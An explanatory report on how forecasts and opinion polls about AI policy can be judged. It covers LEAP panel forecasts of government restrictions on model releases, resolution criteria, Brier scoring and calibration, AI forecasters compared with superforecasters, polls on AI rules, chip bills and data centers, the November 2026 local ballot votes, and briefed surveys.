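A standing panel can show whether people have changed their minds, because the same people answer a question more than once. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey nine months earlier, about AI's impact on society by 2040. The scale reaches 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

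In the ninth wave of the survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, experts forecast when the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, which leaves a 25% chance that it happens later or never.

Panelists who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the first restriction might come from the EU, which was due to gain new powers under the AI Act in August 2026. Others argued that governments don't need to act if companies hold back dangerous models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

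### A directive that came three days late

On June 12, a US government directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not meet the resolution criterion, the written rule for deciding whether the forecast event has happened, because the models were already out. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9. If the directive had counted, the event would have happened years before the median forecast.

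That is a fair reading of "initial public release", but an official who wants to know whether governments will cut off access to the most advanced models would probably say that a government had just done so. The criterion made the question answerable but narrower than what most readers of the forecast care about.

A closer case came two weeks later, when OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a group of government-approved partners after a request from the White House, according to CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026). This time the restriction applied from the start, apparently for safety or security reasons, and the US government was one of the three governments in the question.

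It's less clear that the government "restricted" anything. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, places the request in the context of an executive order that asks companies to submit new models for review voluntarily. But he also relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which sounds like more than advice. The summary line "So much for voluntary review" appears on Washenko (2026), *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

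When the Forecasting Research Institute explained its decision about Anthropic, it referred to a directive that restricts a release, so an agreement reached under pressure may not qualify. It said it would follow the news about GPT-5.6 but does not appear to have announced a ruling by early December 2026. A better criterion would have specified whether a request counts if the company complies. The IAPS workshop faced the same problem with private contractors and specified that a contract was voluntary if the company willingly signed it, even if the government later used legal powers to speed up the work.

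### Forecasts about data centers

LEAP has also covered the infrastructure behind AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, panelists forecast the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centers, meaning those that can draw at least 100 megawatts. The median expert expected capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. For another LEAP question, panelists forecast the share of US electricity that will go to AI.

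Rules affect the outcomes in both questions, but neither question is about the rules themselves. If capacity reaches only 60 gigawatts by 2030, the cause could be state moratoriums, a shortage of power plants or chips, or investors losing interest. To show what rules it expects, the panel would have to forecast them directly, for example whether a given number of US states will have a moratorium in force on a given date. Chip export controls and tracking would suit such questions well, because Congress and the Commerce Department publish their decisions.

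### Turning a story into questions

Some forecasting questions come from scenarios. For its forecasting pilot Foretell, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote three scenarios about AI and tensions between the US and China. In one, the two countries maintain a tense balance between economic and security interests. In another, tensions subside as a global AI industry grows. In the third, globalization breaks down and AI becomes increasingly national. CSET wanted a crowd of forecasters, instead of a single expert, to judge how technology and security would change over the next five years.

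People would never agree on whether "globalization breaks down" had happened, so a crowd has to forecast an indicator instead, such as whether US chip exports to China will fall below a certain value next year. A good indicator is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose exports have a 60% chance of falling below that value in one scenario and a 20% chance in another. If the two scenarios seemed equally likely before, the first is three times as likely as the second once exports have fallen that far. An indicator that is equally likely in both scenarios doesn't help tell them apart, however accurately people forecast it.

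The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, held a workshop called AI Pathways in 2023. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI takes off and how much companies and countries cooperate. Experts listed developments that would make each scenario more likely and ranked them. The organizers then looked for US government policies and agreements between AI labs that could affect the twenty or so developments ranked highest, and wrote forecasting questions about those policies and agreements. Small teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters answered the questions over two days.

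The workshop estimated the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, both with and without rules on hardware. An actor was at the forefront if it had done a training run with at least roughly a tenth of the compute used for the first transformative AI. The medians were 51% and 68%, and the lower one is presumably for the case with the rules, since controls on chips should limit the number of actors at the forefront.

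A 17-point difference would matter to a government, but only five or six people answered each question on average, so one person changing their mind could move the median a lot. Metaculus warns against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the 51% may include effects of whatever prompted governments to adopt strict hardware rules, as well as effects of the rules themselves. For example, a serious accident could lead to the rules and also reduce the number of actors by scaring off investors. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes this objection to conditional prediction markets, arguing that no wording of the resolution criterion can capture the causal claim people usually have in mind. Also, only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can ever score the forecast for the other.

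The workshop also produced a story about compute governance in which the US leads the world towards a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations, and China complies because its access to chips depends on doing so. In the story, GPT-5 appears in mid-2025, and OpenAI did release it that August. Export controls also keep China at least five years behind in the story, but by 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. Because this was a story rather than a forecast, its writers gave no probabilities for these details, so neither detail can be scored.

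### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The usual score for a forecast of a single event is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Experts gave a 25% chance that a government restricts a release by 2028. Their score, where lower is better, will be (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if this happens and (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if it doesn't. A decision that the GPT-5.6 agreement counts as a restriction would immediately give them the worse score. The score can therefore depend more on how one word in the criterion is interpreted than on what the forecasters know about AI.

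The Brier score rewards honesty. If someone believes the chance is q but reports p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe, which makes the first term zero. Someone who believes an event has a 25% chance and reports 25% expects a score of 0.1875. Reporting 10% to seem level-headed would raise the expected score to 0.21.

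LEAP's panelists gave several dates for the same event, which amounts to three yes-or-no forecasts. The table shows how the experts' medians would score under four possible outcomes. Each date is read as the end of that year.

| When the first restriction comes | 25% by 2028 | 50% by 2030 | 75% by 2034 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.29 |
| 2029 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
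| 2032 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| After 2034 or never | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.29 |

Comparing forecasters too early makes those who expected governments to act look better than they should, because policy questions tend to resolve sooner when governments do act. A restriction in 2027 would settle all three forecasts that year, but if governments impose no restriction, the last forecast will stay open until 2035.

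### Why a few rare events prove little

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time, so a single 25% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. In the instructions to its language models, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists calibration and resolution as the two components of the Brier score. Resolution here means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, and is unrelated to resolution criteria.

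Good forecasters need to be well calibrated and to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 bills become law. A forecaster who gives every bill a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which bills are more likely to pass, and gets a Brier score of 0.16. Another gives 80% to 20 bills, of which 16 pass, and 5% to the other 80, of which four pass. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores better, at 0.07.

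There are too few major AI rules to judge a forecaster's calibration reliably. If a forecaster gives four independent government actions a 25% chance each, and those probabilities are right, there is a 32% chance that none of them happens (0.75⁴). If the true chance of each action is only 10%, there is a 66% chance that none happens (0.9⁴). Seeing none happen is therefore some evidence that the forecasts were too high, but not enough to dismiss the forecaster.

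The margin-of-error formula for polls shows how many events it would take. To check to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, that events with a 25% forecast happen a quarter of the time, one needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 288

The events being forecast also have to be independent. Government decisions on AI often aren't, because one alarming incident could lead the US, the UK and the EU to act in the same month. Three correct forecasts would then be little better evidence of a forecaster's skill than one.

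### How good the forecasters have been

AI rules offer so few test cases that the best available evidence is how well the same kinds of people have forecast other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 near-term questions from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public, though both underestimated AI progress.

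Two LEAP forecasts are further examples. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That meant solving only five of 15 problems, but it still happened about five years earlier than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that in spring 2026, experts predicted AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

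This bias probably carries over to forecasts of regulation, though not always in the same direction. People who expect dangerous capabilities later than they actually arrive may also expect governments to restrict releases later than they actually do. But they could overestimate the chance of a government-led AI project, since several participants in the IAPS workshop thought very fast progress would leave the government too little time to start one.

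*Long range subjective probability* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) examined political forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise gave no advantage. Chip controls may be more like nuclear weapons than borders, because they also depend on technical bottlenecks that specialists understand. But the study deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, and AI policy in 2026 has changed quickly and often.

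### Forecasts by AI

Language models now make forecasts too, usually by searching the news, producing several estimates and combining them. In February 2026, LEAP published its panel's predictions of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Around that time, the best models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that they would catch up in November 2026.

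By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The panel forecast when AI would outperform superforecasters, not match them, so its dates aren't wrong yet, but they look too late.

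However, the superforecasters' score dates from 2024, and the models have answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but Hatch argues in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that only a contest on the same questions, at the same time and under the same rules could show which forecasts better. His objection is reasonable, though he has an interest in the answer because he writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

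The result on market questions needs a further caution because entrants receive the current market price with each question. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 of them did worse than the price they were given and that none reliably did better after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

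Metaculus runs a contest closer to the one Hatch wants, in which its best human forecasters, called Pros, and AI systems answer the same questions about the future. In spring 2025, a team of Pros beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Individually, Pros still took the top four places. Hatch would add that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, but it seems unlikely that superforecasters would have a large advantage over the bots.

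Language models are known to hedge too much. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that when the right answer was around 85%, models often gave a forecast of around 60%. A common correction, Platt scaling, pushes forecasts away from 50%. As a simplified illustration, suppose it squares the odds. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 2.25 to 1, or 69%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that this kind of recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, about the size of the gap between models and superforecasters early in the year.

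The same correction could make forecasts of rare policy events worse. It turns a 20% forecast into 6%, which is an improvement only if the model's original forecast was also too close to 50% on that question. The strength of the correction is estimated from questions that have already resolved, and few of those are about AI treaties.

Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI forecasters for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. The forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, admits that he didn't accept them. He suspects that the question is too unlike the elections and wars on which forecasters build their records. He has a motive to doubt the forecasts, because he belongs to a movement that has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. But Hatch, who has no such stake, also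 lists policy and geopolitics among the areas where nobody has properly compared humans with machines.

The Brier score won't show which of the two systems was better. They will score 0.0001 and 0.0005 if there is no treaty, and 0.98 and 0.96, both very poor scores, if there is one.

AI forecasters could help more with smaller questions, such as whether a committee will vote on a chip bill by March or whether the Commerce Department will meet a deadline. One of the two systems took five minutes to answer a question about the common cold, at a cost of $8. At that price, the 288 forecasts needed for the calibration check would cost about $2,300, and human experts could answer a sample of the same questions on the same day.

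## Public opinion polls on AI rules, chips and data centers

Readers can't check an opinion poll against later events the way they can check a forecast. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, reports that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast. Checking that figure directly would mean asking more than 260 million other adults, so readers have to judge it by how the pollsters chose their respondents and what they asked them.

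### How 2,140 people stand in for a country

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, interviewed between September 24 and 28, 2026. They belong to a probability panel, a standing group of survey-takers whom NORC recruited at random. NORC draws households at random from a list that covers about 97% of the US household population, so it knows each household's chance of selection. It contacts the selected households by mail, email, phone or a visit.

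People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, often in return for small rewards, and nobody knows what chance any particular American had of joining. These panels are cheap and fast. The AI Policy Institute completed its June chip poll on web panels in a single day. The institute doesn't say that the panels recruited members at random, so they were presumably opt-in.

Members of a probability panel are partly volunteers too, because they can refuse. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) gives the figures for a July poll on the same panel. The recruitment rate was 24.9%, and 29.7% of the members invited to that poll completed it:

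0.249 × 0.297 ≈ 0.074

Only about 7% of the people NORC tried to reach ended up in the results. The other 93% may have different views, but NORC chose whom to approach at random. An opt-in pollster doesn't know how many people never saw the sign-up page, or who they were.

Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers to match the population. In July, AP-NORC weighted by age, gender, region, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election, and the AI Policy Institute uses similar variables. An opt-in poll depends more on this step, because the weights have to correct for who signed up as well as for who refused.

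### The price of weighting

Weighting also makes a poll's results less precise. Suppose that 10 of 100 respondents belong to a group that makes up 30% of the population. Each of them gets a weight of 3, and each of the other 90 gets about 0.78. If one unusual person happens to be among the 10, that person's answer has nearly four times the influence of an answer from any of the other 90. Under a standard approximation, the number of unweighted respondents who would give the same precision is

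effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

which comes to about 69 here, so the pollster has lost the equivalent of 31 interviews.

The design effect expresses this loss, along with any loss from the way the pollster drew the sample, as a single number. Readers can work it out from a published margin of error. A simple random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of about 2.12 points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9:

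design effect = (2.9 / 2.12)² ≈ 1.87

effective sample size = 2,140 / 1.87 ≈ 1,140

The September poll is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people. The table compares it with three others, including Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute.

| Poll | Respondents | Simple random margin | Reported margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
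|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.87 | 1,140 |
| AP-NORC, July 2026 | 1,165 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.66 | 700 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,023 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 1.62 | 630 |
| Bryson Gillette, fall 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

Bryson Gillette's poll, in the last row, looks best only because its reported margin of error is the one for a simple random sample. Bryson Gillette also weighted its results, so the true margin must be larger. It would be 3.0 points with the design effect from AP-NORC's September poll.

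Even a corrected margin of error covers only part of the error in an opt-in poll. It describes how much the results would vary if the pollster repeated the same procedure, but every repeat would draw on the kind of people who join web panels.

### Large majorities for unspecified rules

Besides the 64% who think AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC found that 8% think it is too slow and about a quarter think the pace is right. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Party figures are less precise because they come from fewer people. In the smaller July poll the margins were 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans, and the margin for the difference between them would be

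√(5.4² + 6.0²) ≈ 8.1

The September gap of 22 points is far larger than that, so the parties really do differ.

AP-NORC asked US adults how important various AI goals should be for the government, which is closer to a policy question than whether AI is moving too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to say what they would give up for it. A moratorium on new models and a requirement for an off switch would both serve the goal of human control, but supporters of one might well oppose the other.

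Americans don't have much faith in the people who would write the rules, either. In the same poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI. On that issue, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Even among people who say they love AI, 57% wanted more. Navigator, a progressive polling group, had found 60% in favor of more regulation in December 2025. If both polls had 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.6, the margin of error for the change would be a little over five points, so support probably did rise, but the true increase could be quite small.

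The change in priorities was much clearer. The share of Americans who included AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Most Americans already wanted more regulation, but in 2026 many more of them came to think it was urgent. That matters to legislators because voters seldom punish politicians over an issue they rarely think about. Even so, 61% picked inflation and the cost of living.

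### When "none of the above" wins

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a spring 2025 RAND survey of 2,000 adults from RAND's American Life Panel. Respondents used a ten-point scale to rate how important it is that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", and 48% chose 10 while 78% chose 6 or higher. Few people oppose safety or responsibility, so this shows little more than that the public doesn't want AI left entirely alone. People who agree that someone should control AI may still disagree about who.

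Respondents then had to say whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options, shown in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a particular kind of organization, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

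Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. The list had no "don't know" option, so people without a view had little else to choose. But the answer could also express a firm view that none of these organizations deserves trust, which many Americans seem to hold. When Navigator Research let people name up to three regulators they trusted most, 17% said they trusted none of those listed.

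A statistical model of respondents' choices provides some evidence for the no-opinion reading. People who thought it important for the US to lead in AI were more likely to choose any of the named options over "none of the above". Compared with people in households earning under $25,000, those in households earning $100,000 or more had 2.9 times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above", with the other factors in the model held constant. Men had 2.6 times the odds of women. Survey researchers often see a similar pattern in "don't know" answers to political questions, so many of the people who chose "none of the above" probably hadn't formed a view. A separate "don't know" option would have provided stronger evidence, because poorer people may also have chosen "none of the above" out of distrust of institutions.

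The question has another weakness as a measure of views on regulation. Someone who wants private companies to run AI systems under strict federal inspection would have to answer "private firms", and the data would not show their support for inspection. Sargent and colleagues chose this wording because they thought people would find it easier to say who should run AI than to judge abstract forms of governance. That is reasonable, but it means the answers reflect views on who should operate AI as much as who should oversee it.

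For each extra point of importance that respondents gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher, so the odds were 2.8 times as high at a rating of 10 as at a rating of 5. Respondents who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

Stated concern about China also doesn't always match what people do. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chatbot became the most downloaded app in both major app stores, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*.

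A politician can therefore promise "oversight" with little risk, but shouldn't assume that the 78% will support a particular agency. Opinions this unsettled could change a lot once a campaign begins, and a survey that presents the arguments first may better indicate where they would end up.

### Whom other countries trust

Americans are split on whether they trust the US to regulate AI effectively. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% have a lot or some trust and 47% have little or none.

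Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. The median shares who did were 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. The EU had a comprehensive AI law by then and the US did not, but few respondents are likely to have compared the legislation, so their answers may simply reflect how much they like each power.

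A median across countries gives Greece the same weight as India, whose population is more than a hundred times larger, so it isn't a world average. Pew also surveyed people in different ways: Americans online or by phone, Australians through a mostly online probability panel, and people in some other countries through home visits. People may answer more politely in person, so a difference of a few points between two countries may reflect the interview method rather than views on AI.

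Trust in a regulator also doesn't always go together with wanting more rules. A German who trusts the EU may be content with the AI Act as it stands, while an American who distrusts the federal government may want much stricter laws but doubt they will ever pass.

### Three chip bills in one sentence each

Most voters have probably never thought about export rules for chipmaking equipment, so when the AI Policy Institute polled likely voters about three chip bills in June, it described each bill in a sentence before asking for a view. The table is based on the institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), with the descriptions shortened.

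| Bill | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Republican support | Democratic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Strengthens congressional oversight of exports of advanced AI chips to countries of concern | 66% | 13% | 21% | 72% | 63% |
| MATCH Act | Makes companies in allied nations follow US companies' rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 14% | 23% | 77% | 59% |
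| Chip Security Act | Makes chip exporters add checks and report signs of diversion to banned countries or users | 60% | 15% | 24% | 68% | 57% |

Each bill would keep majority support even if everyone who was unsure came to oppose it. A bigger doubt is how much the supporters knew about the bills. The institute didn't ask whether they had heard of them, and it described each bill's purpose but no drawbacks, such as lost sales or friction with allies. For the Chip Security Act, it mentioned "checks" but not that exporters might have to verify a chip's location after selling it, which the industry objects to.

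Support for the three bills varied by only six points, even though the bills do quite different things. Many respondents were probably judging each bill mainly by whether they thought hostile countries should get advanced American technology. If so, the poll is much better evidence of that attitude than of opinion on the details of any bill.

Republicans supported all three bills more than Democrats did, although Democrats are more worried about the pace of AI. With roughly 370 people in each party and the design effect from the earlier table, a party gap has to be about eight or nine points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 18-point gap on the MATCH Act is well above that threshold, and the nine-point gap on the AI OVERWATCH Act is borderline. Only the MATCH Act's description named China, which may explain why it divided the parties most.

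When the institute also asked people to choose between priorities, 64% preferred "restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security", and 25% preferred helping American companies sell more technology. Even someone who thinks restrictions are almost never needed could accept the first option because of the words "when needed". The wording also implies that restrictions protect security. Most of the Clark Center's economists expected export controls to increase China's presence in the chip industry, and a voter who agreed with them might see more sales as the safer policy.

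The poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, supports the bills. Announcing the results, its executive director, Daniel Colson, said that voters "support smart export controls, regardless of political party". The institute's position doesn't make the numbers wrong, and it published its questions in full, so anyone can see how it described the bills. But it had little reason to spend interview time on the case against them. The 64% is the least trustworthy result because it depends most on a single phrase.

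### Data centers in the polls

Data centers are more familiar than export licences because people can live next to one and see their electricity bills rise. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 members of the Understanding America Study, another probability panel. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report the results in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (2026), published by the university's Schaeffer Center.

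Seventy-eight percent of respondents said the government was doing too little to regulate data centers, and 76% said the same about AI. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say this about data centers (88% to 69%). The share was only slightly lower among people who use AI every day, at 73%, so this view isn't confined to people who avoid AI.

The figures for AI and data centers are nearly identical, so, as with the chip poll, many people may have given one general answer twice. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's findings suggest that this answer might be about distrust. When it comes to developing data centers, 71% of respondents don't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest, and 59% don't trust the national government at all. At least some of them must want more regulation from a government they don't trust, perhaps because they trust the companies even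 less.

Respondents who answer "too little" may want anything from stricter noise limits to a total ban, and "the government" could mean Washington, the state or the town council. Questions about a local project are more concrete. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from earlier in 2026 found that only 11% of Americans would support an AI data center in their community, according to Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). In September 2025, 44% had said they would welcome one nearby (Fortune, 2025). The two pollsters asked different questions, so the gap doesn't measure a change in opinion, though support has probably fallen. In an NBC News exit poll in November 2026, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

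### Forty-one votes on November 3

Few polls on AI policy are followed by a vote on the same subject. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They voted against data centers in all but one. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters rejected data center development.

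Other tallies differ. Fortune counted 45 measures in the November election, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 46 restrictive results out of 47 for the year up to November 13. Each tally depends on decisions about which measures are about data centers and which outcomes count as defeats for them. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), sorts the outcomes of differently worded measures into "restrict" and "allow" to add them up.

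That sorting groups very different measures together. Times Republican lists outright bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use, voter-approval requirements and advisory questions among them. Mahoney writes that voters outside Harwood, North Dakota, either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. That claim is too strong if some of the measures were only advisory. In Maine, at least eight towns approved bans, but seven of the bans last only 180 days, according to The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. Only North Berwick made its ban permanent, with 78% in favor.

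Harwood's vote is also an unclear measure of opinion on data centers, although it was reported as a vote in their favor. The town of about 940 people voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required independent reviews and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the measure would not have affected the data center already under development there, and that the mayor, who opposed the measure, disputes that the result was a simple referendum on data centers. Residents who backed the measure blame a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). A resident could dislike data centers and still vote no because the extra reviews would also burden other businesses.

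### What the votes confirm

A common objection to polls is that people can tell a pollster data centers need more regulation without risking any tax revenue or construction jobs. The votes answer that objection because voters in these towns stood to lose both, at least where the measure was binding, and most of them still chose restrictions. This happened in both Republican and Democratic places, which fits the poll finding that majorities in both parties want more regulation.

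The USC survey found that 78% of adults want more regulation of data centers, the exit poll found that 76% of voters would oppose one in their community, and 77% of voters on the local measures rejected data centers. The similarity of these percentages is mostly a coincidence, because they come from three different groups answering three different questions.

The towns aren't a random sample of the country either. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, Stanciuc reports, and a campaign against data centers helped many communities there draft the ballot language. More than half of the measures nationwide began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mahoney. Residents are most likely to gather signatures where a company has proposed a project and many neighbors already oppose it.

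Suppose opposition to data centers is spread evenly from 30% to 90% across towns of equal size, so the national average is 60%. If campaigners put measures on the ballot only in towns where opposition is above 60%, they will win every vote. Opposition in those towns will average 75%, which is 15 points higher than in the country as a whole.

Counting the measures won exaggerates opinion further, because a town that votes 55% for a ban counts as much as one that votes for it overwhelmingly. Monterey Park, California, passed a permanent ban in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Turnout matters too, since polls of all adults include many people who don't vote.

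A fairer test of polling would be to survey a town just before it votes, using the exact words on the ballot, and compare the survey with the vote. This would show whether people vote the way they say they will, but not whether the national figure is right.

Polls on the chip bills can't be checked against a popular vote, because the US holds no national referendums and towns have no say over exports. So nobody will learn how the 66% of respondents who support the AI OVERWATCH Act would have voted after hearing a campaign against it.

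## Briefed surveys, citizen deliberation and choice experiments

Most people who answer a poll on AI rules have spent little time thinking about them. Siu (2025) writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* that AI policy is often so complex and fast-changing that everyday views on it are hard to capture. She is associate director of Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which gives people information and time to discuss it before asking what they think. Other researchers add a written briefing to an ordinary survey, or make people choose between packages of rules so that they have to set priorities.

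### Ten arguments about one rule

From July 30 to August 7, 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran a briefed survey on AI with 1,202 US adults. Respondents read background and opposing arguments before giving their views. According to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text for accuracy and balance and checked that it made the strongest arguments.

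The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes about 20 minutes. Its main proposal would require AI programs to pass a test before companies or agencies use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an approved third party would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal, alternating with five against, and said how convincing they found each one.

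| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent mass harm, as with new drugs | 83% | Wait for clear evidence, or innovation suffers | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat their rivals | 84% | Industry can test faster than government | 64% |
| AI errors have already done lasting harm | 84% | Existing liability law is enough | 62% |
| Companies use AI to exploit customers | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them | 59% |
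| Many programs treat some groups worse | 77% | Officials would put their own bias into the tests | 69% |

Every argument convinced a majority, so many people must have found both sides convincing. In the last row, at least 46% (77 + 69 − 100) did, which makes sense because a person can worry about both biased software and biased officials.

Respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labeled "just tolerable", and 70% gave it a 6 or more. Just afterward, in their final answer, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it. At least 9% of respondents therefore favored a rule they had rated no better than tolerable. A campaign against the rule would probably win over these reluctant supporters first.

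The expert review doesn't guarantee that the two sides were equally persuasive. One argument for testing described a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people of cheating on unemployment insurance, causing some of them to lose their homes. It was the most effective of the ten arguments, with 47% calling it very convincing. None of the arguments against testing included a comparable story, such as one about patients who waited years for a useful program, and none put a figure on the costs.

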